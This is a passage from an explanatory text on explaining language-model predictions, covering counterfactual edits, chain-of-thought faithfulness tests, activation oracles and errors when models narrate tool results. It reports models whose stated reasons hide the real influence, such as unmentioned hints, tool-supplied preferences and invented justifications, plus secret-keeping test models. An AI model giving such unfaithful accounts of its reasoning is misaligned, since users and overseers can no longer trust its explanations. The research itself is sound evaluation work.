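6. Show the shortest fluent survivor with both predictions. If there is none, tell the user that the search found nothing.

Suppose a generator proposes "The plot is slow but the acting is dull", which has a 0.19 probability of being positive. The interface changes "slow" back to "thin" and gets 0.20, which is still negative, so that edit was unnecessary. It then changes "dull" back to "superb" as well, and the prediction returns to positive. The trimmed counterfactual therefore only replaces "superb" with "dull". An interface can use a generator that changes too much, as long as it trims the result. Trimming doesn't guarantee the closest counterfactual, because a different word might have flipped the prediction with a smaller change.

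The fresh context in step 3 matters a great deal. In a chat, the explained model's input includes the original prediction and the request for a text with the opposite label. Madsen and colleagues warn that it may then give the opposite label only because the user has just asked for it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured the effect by checking the same edits both ways. The figures are the share of edits that produced the label or number the model had been asked to aim for:

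| Explained model and task | Fresh context | Earlier chat kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, school mathematics | 0% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, predicting income | 67% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes/no decisions about people | 33% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, film reviews | 92% | 54% |

Leaving the chat in place makes bad counterfactuals look good in the first two rows and valid ones look bad in the last two. Someone who checks an edit by asking "and what would you predict now?" in the same conversation would not notice either error.

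In one mathematics example, Llama-3.1-70B failed to write a counterfactual that led it to the requested answer. In the original problem, a box of sweets weighs 2 pounds, and someone triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and then doubles the total, which gives 16. Asked to change the problem so that its own answer would be 25, the model changed the first weight to 3 pounds. When it solved the new problem separately, it answered 26, although the correct answer is 22.

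Randomness in a language model's output can also make an edit appear to flip the prediction when it has no real effect. If the model gives a different label at random 10% of the time and the interface tries 20 such edits, there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear to work. The interface should use the least random setting available and rerun the edit it selects before showing it.

When the search fails, the reply should report only what was tried, for example "none of the 20 edits I tried changed the prediction", because a failed search doesn't show that the prediction can't be changed.

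### Asking for the smallest edit

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (September 2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reported a way to measure how close a model's counterfactuals come to the best possible one. They wrote tabular data as sentences and used so few features that they could run the model on every possible input. The income task gives a person's age and education and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible people. The other tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

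Knowing the prediction for every input, the researchers could find the nearest one with the opposite label, z_M, and compute the *excess distance* of the model's own proposal z′ from the original z:

Excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z_M)

The distance d divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range, then averages over the features. If a 30-year-old would have to be 35 for the prediction to flip, and the model proposes 45, the excess is 10 years. Dividing that by the age range of 79 and averaging over two features gives about 0.06.

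They tested seven language models, from Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always flipped the prediction, but with much larger changes than necessary. All of o3's proposals were valid on all three tasks but overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. To get a house priced above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. As with the full rewrite of the film review, the prediction flips, but the user learns almost nothing about where the prediction changes.

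When asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. On house prices, Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 100% to 15%. The few edits that did flip the prediction were very close to the smallest possible, mostly because those inputs were already near the decision boundary. Across all models and tasks, the share of proposals that were exactly minimal rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

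The researchers tested two benign explanations for the failures. To check whether the boundary was too unstable to find, they reworded the income prompt 50 times and ran Llama 3.3 70B on each version. Its predictions changed only in a narrow band, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings. To check whether the models were unable to work out distances, they had o3 pick the nearest of four options in 1,000 trials. It chose correctly every time but still failed at the main task.

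The models did not seem to try to predict their own behaviour. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces from the house price task. The model compared distances correctly, but it wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model and never considered what it would itself predict. Instructing it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is unsurprising, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

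The interface can shorten an edit that flips the prediction but changes too much, but it has to discard one that changes too little to flip it. It therefore makes sense to ask the explained model for any edit that flips the prediction and let the software minimise it. However, the stability test suggests that the smallest flips are also the least dependable, because shortening moves a counterfactual towards the narrow band where predictions depend on wording. The interface can show the probability, if it has one, or report how often the prediction stays flipped after rewording.

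### Does a larger model do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, but a year later Kalyvas and colleagues found a very strong one between size and success. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models edited film reviews and texts from a second task, which was to decide whether one statement follows from another. The rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

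That average conceals where the improvement happens. These are the flip rates with the simplest prompt:

| Model | Parameters | Film reviews | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B | 3% | 22% |
| | 3B | 44% | 21% |
| | 8B | 80% | 65% |
| | 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| | 3B | 22% | 55% |
| | 7B | 65% | 80% |
| | 14B | 81% | 84% |
| | 32B | 92% | 95% |
| | 72B | 94% | 94% |

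On film reviews, Llama gained 77 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters but only 2 points between 8 billion and 70 billion, though each range spans about three doublings. Qwen gained 9 to 13 points in total from 14 billion to 72 billion. All the models with a published size that Mayne and colleagues tested had at least 27 billion parameters, so they were already past the range where scores rise steeply.

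The tasks also require different kinds of knowledge. To flip a film review, a model has to find the word that carries the opinion and replace it with its opposite. Any competent reader could do this, and a word like "dull" moves the review well past the decision boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, but that did little harm here because a word can't be changed in small steps. Age and floor area can be, so to choose the smallest sufficient change, a model has to know whether its own prediction flips at 34 or at 35, and it would not learn that from anything it has read about incomes.

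Madsen and colleagues anticipated this distinction, noting that a model could pass the flip test without self-knowledge if it imitates people well both when it labels a text and when it edits one. In their tests of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models, counterfactuals worked consistently only for film reviews, and only for Llama 2 and Mistral. Both newer studies can reasonably be read as evidence that scale improves this imitation, but not that it improves a model's knowledge of its own decision boundaries. Running the ten models of different sizes on the income task would test this directly.

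Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results loosely fit the same pattern. They tested three pairs of smaller and larger models on six datasets. In a fresh context, the larger model had the higher validity in 12 of the 18 comparisons, although they describe the opposite trend in their summary. The task affected validity more than model size did. Six of their seven models had a validity of 84% or more on film reviews, but none exceeded 13% on mathematics.

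The wording of the prompt had mixed effects in both studies. Kalyvas and colleagues compared their simple prompt with a *rationale-guided* one, in which the model first lists the words behind its prediction and then changes only those. They measured the share of changed words that human annotators had marked as evidence. If "superb" is marked and the model changes both "superb" and "plot", the score is one half. The rationale-guided edits had the highest score of the three prompts tested in 15 of 20 settings, and were also the closest to the original in 15.

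Asking for reasons first made the edits look more sensible to a person but did not generally make them flip the prediction more often. The flip rate averaged 63%, compared with 62% for the simple prompt and 65% for a prompt that kept the original prediction in view while the model wrote the edit. For the three largest Qwen models, it was lower than with the simple prompt on both tasks, by as much as 11 points. Nobody showed these edits to users, but an interface that ranked counterfactuals by how reasonable they seem would favour edits like these. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' tests, a similar prompt raised Mistral-Small's validity on mathematics from 0% to 72% and lowered Llama-3.3-70B's on yes/no decisions from 90% to 47%.

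*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model explained its predictions in words, and other language models used the explanations to predict what it would do with a similar input, usually a real record that differed in one or two features. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. Among the Qwen 3 models, which start at 0.6 billion parameters, larger models gave steadily better explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The researchers conclude that size stops mattering much past a modest level of ability, which agrees with the flattening in the table above. Because the models didn't write the edited inputs themselves, the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 could find its own boundary on the income task.

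### What a verified flip establishes

If the classifier scores a sentence 0.90 with "superb" and 0.20 with "dull", and nothing else in the sentence changes, that word accounts for the difference between the outputs. This holds even if a poor generator produced the edit.

The flip doesn't show which change caused it, because the edit both removed a word of praise and added a word of criticism. Deleting "superb" without replacing it gave 0.35, which suggests that losing the praise caused most of the change, but the deletion also left a broken sentence. Other edits might also flip the prediction, such as "The acting is never superb" or a change to a word that has nothing to do with quality. A user who sees only one flip may conclude that the classifier bases its prediction on the acting, when it would have reacted to "dull" anywhere in the text.

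A single pair can also suggest a pattern that doesn't exist. Wu and colleagues studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model had labelled "This woman is looking out the window" neutral. Changing "is looking" to "isn't looking" changed the label to contradiction, but changing it to "is not looking" didn't. When they tried both forms on 895 other examples, each flipped the prediction about 43% of the time. Replacing the first word with "no", as in "No woman is looking out the window", flipped it far more often, 93% of the time.

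Flips are more decisive as evidence against a stated reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women, which should make no difference under that principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The principle alone therefore can't account for the choice, though the two answers don't reveal what either model was actually weighing.

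## Asking for a written rationale

The principle that GPT-5.2 stated in the car dilemma was a rationale, and only a second run of the model showed that the principle could not account for the choice. A user who types "why?" into a chat window gets a rationale without that second run. How much the rationale can reveal depends first on which model wrote it and when.

### Who writes the reason

An interface can present three kinds of text as the reason for a prediction:

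- A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the explained model writes before it answers.
- A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that the explained model writes after it has answered.
- An *outside rationale* is a justification that a different model writes.

For the film review, every kind of rationale might read "The reviewer criticises the plot but praises the acting more strongly." A chain of thought can help to cause the answer, because the words a language model has already written are part of its input as it continues. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from whether the text describes the decision accurately. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, so it can't have helped to cause that answer, but it could still describe the decision accurately.

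An outside rationale has the weakest connection to the prediction. In InterroLang, Feldhus and colleagues first gave this job to GPT-Neo, which saw the input text and the classifier's label. If x is the text, f the classifier and g the model that writes, then

rationale = g(x, f(x)).

This formula depends on the classifier only through its label. Suppose that one film classifier relies on "superb" and another on the mere presence of the word "acting". If both label the review positive, the writing model gets the same prompt for both, so its rationale can't distinguish them. If a third classifier wrongly labelled the review negative, the writing model would probably point to the thin plot, which would also sound reasonable.

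InterroLang's raters found these rationales more helpful than feature attributions. A rationale from outside the classifier may well help someone judge whether a label makes sense, but it gives no information about how the classifier reached that label.

### Reasoning that steers the answer

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation on the same answers. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein among the scientists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, the mild reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme reason was a hatred of humans.

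Inserting the sentence reduced the share of answers containing the expected item from more than 99% to between 7 and 44%, depending on the model and the sentence. The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer.

Next, the researchers asked what a user of a chat interface would ask: "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" These are the shares of replies that gave the inserted reason:

| Model | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
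|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Most of the other replies gave a respectable reason that had not affected the answer, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. The rates are somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers asked the question after every run, including runs in which the item stayed on the list. The inserted sentences were also not the models' own reasoning. Even so, when a user asks why a model gave an answer, an interface that stores the chain of thought should show it instead of having the model write a new explanation.

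Readers of a chain of thought have another problem, which is that they can't easily tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by cutting the reasoning off and letting the model finish it 50 times. If V is the share of these runs that reach the original answer when the cut comes just before a step, and Q is the share when it comes just after, then

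importance of the step = Q − V.

In a geometry problem, a step where the model checked its set-up for an error had no effect. A later step with almost the same wording, about the coordinates of one point, raised the share from about 52% to about 94%. Steps that changed the share by more than ten percentage points were fairly rare. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the best result possible given the noise in the measurements. Most of these tests used small models on mathematics problems. An interface that runs the explained model itself could repeat the measurement for any step a user asks about, using about a hundred runs.

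### Planting a hint

The most common test of a chain of thought plants a known influence and checks whether the text mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Among those, count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

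The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (switched and mentioned the hint) / (switched).

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version, which takes questions the model already answers correctly and adds hints toward wrong answers, so that a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be the model's own mistake. The questions are open-ended because a model could pick the hinted option by chance in a multiple-choice question.

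Suppose a language model labels a film review positive. A user adds "A well-known critic calls this review negative", and the label changes to negative. The model's rationale for the new label is that the plot is thin. The plot was just as thin before the user mentioned the critic, so its thinness can't explain the change.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to prompts to favour a particular answer, and found that the models' answers shifted but their reasoning did not mention those features. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that models trained to reason at length before answering also often used a hint without mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*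 (2025), using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every combination of model, task and hint, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the answer had switched.

Evidence on newer models suggests the same, though less clearly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested eleven models in December 2025. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 43.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. These percentages include trials in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it, so they are not disclosure rates.

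Mehta also tried telling the models to look for hints and report them. The share of trials in which they mentioned a hint rose to 100%, but they also appeared to report one in 68.2% of control questions that had none. Some of those reports may be miscounts, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and would have counted "I notice no hints here" as a mention. Accuracy also fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the models followed the misleading hints more often.

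Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied a situation closer to a tool-calling chat. They gave 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, information about a person's preferences along with a question on which people take sides, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. Among the answers that matched the person's preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

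All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The researchers also counted how often a model followed the preference without stating the decision, across all the cases with such information. Every model did this more often with tool results, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points. The exact rates depended on which language model judged the transcripts, but the pattern was the same with a second judge. In an interface, most of the information that shapes a reply comes from tools, and these models were least likely to state the influence of information from that source.

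### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests don't distinguish an incomplete chain of thought from a false one. A short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so a chain of thought may leave out the hint without being false. They support this with two kinds of evidence.

One test replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in as many as 60% in one. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. In at least half of the cases this test could assess for one of the models, it found a step that mattered.

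Second, Zaman and Srivastava had the models write many chains of thought for the same question. The chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the professor hint came close to 90% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. They conclude that the professor results reflect incomplete explanations more than a real mismatch.

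They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought irrelevant. But their first test shows only that the reasoning affected the answer, and reasoning can do that while misrepresenting why it took the direction it did. The 90% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains of thought, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The user of an interface normally sees only one chain of thought, and if it leaves out the professor, the user will be misled, whatever researchers call the fault.

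An interface could use the sampling result by generating several rationales and listing every influence that any of them mentions. The user could then test these influences by removing them from the input one at a time.

### Changing a word

Hints are unusual, and a model might handle them differently from ordinary text. Siegel and colleagues instead insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and run the model again in a fresh context. They then check whether the word changed the prediction and whether the new explanation mentions it.

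In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a text implies that a man is outdoors. In the text, an older man in dark clothing sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building. The model gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text isn't enough to tell. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave 93.8% to the answer that he is outdoors. Its explanation was that he is sweeping the ground, a detail that was also in the original text.

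The simplest measure is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input every time, though, so Siegel and colleagues also count mentions of words that had no influence. Suppose that researchers insert 100 words with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the prediction | 6 | 4 |
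| Word made no difference | 9 | 81 |

The simple measure is 6/10, or 60%. The correlation between influence and mention, called the *phi coefficient*, is

φ = (6·81 − 4·9) / √(10·90·15·85) ≈ 0.42.

It would be 1 if the explanations mentioned exactly the influential words, and about 0 if the mentions were unrelated to influence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same four cases as a training signal, rewarding a model for mentioning a change that influenced its decision or for leaving out one that did not.

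Phi also has a weakness, which is that it favours short explanations, because most inserted words make no difference and it penalises unnecessary mentions heavily. Siegel and colleagues therefore asked each model for explanations of several lengths and measured how well the mentions separated influential words from the rest across all lengths. Among 75 models from 13 families, larger and more accurate models gave more faithful explanations on every measure the researchers used.

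The trend is encouraging for ordinary questions. Siegel and colleagues point out that their tasks tested common sense, where the true reason for a correct answer is usually one that people would also accept. The trend may not hold when the true reason is one that people would reject, such as a prejudice or a shortcut, which is when users most need a faithful explanation.

A single adjective is also a crude change. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts in the input instead. When Mayne and colleagues tried this method on breast cancer patients' records, it produced medically inconsistent records. A model's answers about such records may reveal little about how it handles real ones.

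### Predicting other answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the study that included the car dilemma, Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using real records. They also required only that an explanation help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, not that it list every cause.

The test used 7,000 pairs of similar inputs from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Five language models acted as observers. They predicted the explained model's answer to the second input from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. Their accuracy was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points higher with the explanation, depending on the explained model.

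A rise of five points means more if the observers were already right 90% of the time than if they were right half the time. The researchers therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible, and called the result *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The explained models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. A score of 100% was impossible because the models sometimes answered the same question differently when asked again. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible scores were 78% and 91%, while both actually scored about 35%. NSG also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% across all models for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

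Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the best three models in each family, NSG was 30 to 36% with their own explanations and 28 to 33% with the replacements. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

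The comparison also supports the opposite reading, since around nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation. Large language models presumably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so one can often explain another's predictions. The result offers little support for InterroLang's rationales, because a small classifier that has learned to rely on the word "acting" doesn't weigh evidence as a large language model would.

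### Helpful on average, misleading in a given case

An explanation can help people predict a classifier's labels without identifying the decisive cause. For example, a classifier might rely on the word "acting" and label 100 reviews that contain it positive, although only 90 praise the acting and 10 criticise it. Observers who go by the general tone of each review predict 75 of these labels correctly. After reading a rationale that attributes positive labels to praise for the acting, they predict "positive" for the 90 reviews that praise it and "negative" for the other 10, so they get 90 right.

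NSG is 0.15/0.25, or 60%, far higher than any model's score in the real study. But the rationale misdescribes the classifier for all 100 reviews. It still helps predict the classifier's output because praise and the word "acting" usually occur together. It fails on reviews such as "The acting is dreadful", where they don't, and only such reviews could expose the fault.

Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations after which all five observers made the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8 to 8.8% of cases for the commercial models they list and in 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The explanation of GPT-5.2's choice in the car dilemma was one such case. Users can't identify these explanations from the text, so a good average gives them little protection in any particular case.

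The observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with language models and people. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some background knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. It made almost no difference whether the explained model had written its reasons before or after answering.

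The 28 human participants gained much less. They predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference is about 14 answers out of 700 and could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth count it as an improvement. The explanations clearly made participants more confident in their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

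The participants' notes help explain why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the next question, but others gave a convincing detail that was irrelevant to it. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

### The case for using rationales anyway

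In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that self-explanations are highly plausible and potentially very useful, even though their faithfulness is questionable. They doubt the faithfulness partly because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no record of that process to consult. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

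They also object to tests that alter the input, which include nearly all of those described above. They argue that a changed answer may be random, since language models don't always give the same answer twice, and that models react to trivial changes, such as the removal of a comma. A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, as when it assigns a sentiment to a text after someone has removed every word that expresses one. Edited text can be unnatural enough to cause odd behaviour, and text written by one language model may contain patterns that another can exploit.

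Researchers can address most of this with better experiments. Mayne and colleagues used real records instead of edited ones and measured how much of the error came from randomness. Siegel and colleagues turned off random sampling and kept only the 5% of insertions that sounded most natural. Researchers could also make irrelevant changes and measure how often those alter the answer.

Sensitivity to commas, by contrast, counts against the explanation more than against the test. If removing a comma changes a prediction, the prediction depended on the comma, and a rationale that covers only symptoms or acting is incomplete. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly accept that an explanation was unfaithful if it attributes the model's answer to certain words but the model gives the same answer without them.

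They suggest three uses for rationales: putting the results of other explanation tools into plain language, giving people arguments to consider when making a decision, and showing a group several points of view. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to rule out much of this. The conflict is smaller if users distinguish claims about the input from claims about the model. Anyone can check "The reviewer praises the acting" by reading the review, but checking "The classifier labeled the review positive *because* of the praise" means running the classifier on a different input. A doctor can make good use of a list of symptoms that support a diagnosis even if the model never relied on them, as long as the interface presents the list as an argument and not as an account of what the model did.

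### Training a model to read activations

All of these rationales come from a model that reads text. Another approach gives a model the *activations*, the numbers that the explained model computes internally as it processes an input, and trains it to answer questions about them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task in 2024 as LatentQA. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they collected activations while a model followed a prompt that gave it a trait, such as a persona. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the trait, and the researchers fine-tuned a reader model to give those answers from the activations alone.

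Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on a wider range of questions in *Activation Oracles*. A prompt to one of their oracles might name layer 18, include a few placeholder tokens and ask "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, the software adds an activation v from the explained model to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

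The second term is v, rescaled to the same length as h. The oracles learned from about a million examples, which included questions about instructions the explained model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave clues to a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, so it would mostly give users wrong answers, but the best earlier method that used the model's internals named it only 4% of the time. On another task, in which models followed hidden instructions in encoded text, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

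*Building Better Activation Oracles*, by Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), lists the main faults of these oracles. They make up details, give answers too vague to be wrong, and can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. For example, an oracle that recovered the word "superb" could report a positive sentiment without having read anything about how the model used the word. Its answer would then be much like an outside rationale, but would take more work to produce.

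Bauer and colleagues reduced these faults, mainly by improving the training questions. They had a language model write questions about how the explained model's reasoning would continue, choosing ones whose answers the text so far did not reveal. On their own set of tests, where guessing scores 0, the new oracle scored 0.435 and one trained with the original recipe scored 0.244. The share of answers without invented details reached about 85%.

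They also found that they could easily catch errors by asking the oracle the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. An interface could adopt the same rule and tell users when the replies disagreed. Agreement is weaker evidence for a question such as "Why did the model call this review positive?", because an oracle could give the same plausible guess ten times and nobody has the correct answer to check it against.

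Users of closed models can't access activations or gradients. Bauer and colleagues note that even with an open model, reading the chain of thought often leads to the same insight as an oracle. They think oracles are most useful for open-ended questions about what happens inside a model, such as why it abandoned a line of reasoning, and especially for models that do much of their work without writing it down.

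## Putting tool results into words

An interface can turn a tool's results into a chat reply by inserting them into *templates*, which are sentences with blanks that a developer wrote in advance. It can also use *narration*, in which a language model receives the results and writes the reply.

Suppose a user asks which three words mattered most in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". Deletion gives "superb" a score of 0.55, "acting" 0.07 and "thin" −0.06. A template might produce "The prediction is positive. The three words with the largest effect are superb (+0.55), acting (+0.07) and thin (−0.06)." A narrator might write "The classifier rated this review positive mainly because of 'superb'. 'Acting' helped a little, and 'thin' counted slightly against it." Both replies are accurate, and most people would probably prefer to read the second.

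### Fixed sentences or free prose

TalkToModel, InterroLang and LLMCheckup all use templates to put their tools' results into words. A template can't add a word or a number that the tool did not return, and if its wording is misleading, the developer can fix it once for every future reply. But the sentence stays the same whatever the user has just said. If the user objects, "But isn't 'thin' a serious criticism?", no template fits. A narrator could answer that a reader may take it as one, but deleting the word only raised the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.96.

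An interface can combine the two. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) describes a system built on TalkToModel that compares each question with the ones TalkToModel supports. If the question is similar enough, a fixed operation answers it. Other questions go to Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model, along with the last few exchanges, the patient's values and the analysis on screen. This limits narration to the questions that need it, but no tool has run for those questions, so the answers rest on whatever is on screen and the language model's general knowledge.

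Rewriting a tool's results as fluent prose can make them less informative. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied three language models that answer questions about a passage. An attribution method found the part of the passage that most influenced each answer. GPT-5 mini then tried to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. A template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the attribution results as one fluent sentence, the share rose by only about 2 points.

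The template may have done better because it repeated the evidence word for word, though a template that quoted only the top word made almost no difference. GPT-5 mini stood in for the user in this experiment, and people may benefit more from a readable sentence than it did.

### How a narrator can change a correct result

A narrator could write any of these sentences after receiving the correct scores for the film review:

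| Error | What the narrator writes | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | "'Thin' also counted in the review's favour." | "Thin" scored −0.06 |
| Wrong rank | "'Superb' mattered most, followed by 'thin'." | "Acting" came second |
| Omitted feature | "The words that mattered were 'acting' and 'thin'." | "Superb" had by far the largest effect |
| Unsupported causal story | "The classifier discounted the weak plot because 'but' came after it." | Nothing about "but" or about how words interact |
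| World knowledge given as the model's reason | "Audiences forgive a thin plot if the acting is good, so the classifier chose positive." | Nothing about audiences |

Software can catch the first three errors by comparing the sentence with the scores. The last two, which also sound the most like explanations, are harder to catch because the tool's output neither confirms them nor rules them out.

### How often narrators make these errors

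The measured rates come from tabular models explained with SHAP, and they show only whether the text matches the SHAP values, not whether those values describe the model well. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write explanations for people whom a classifier had marked down for a bad outcome, such as a refused loan or a rejected application to law school. Each model explained 400 cases and received the three features with the largest SHAP values for each one. These are the shares of statements that matched the data:

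| Narrator | Direction of effect | Order of importance | Feature's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

With three features in each explanation, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reverse a sign in about one in 25 explanations. GPT-4o mini averaged almost one reversed sign per explanation. A developer who picks a small model to save money therefore loses a lot of accuracy. The models omitted features less often than they reversed signs. The three larger models mentioned nearly every feature they received, and the two small ones mentioned 94% and 97%.

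In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a *plausible falsehood*. In data on employees, one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. When all three features favoured a student whom the classifier expected to fail, the Mistral models sometimes invented a problem, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

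These errors also affected some groups more than others. More women than men in the employee data had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such differences in accuracy.

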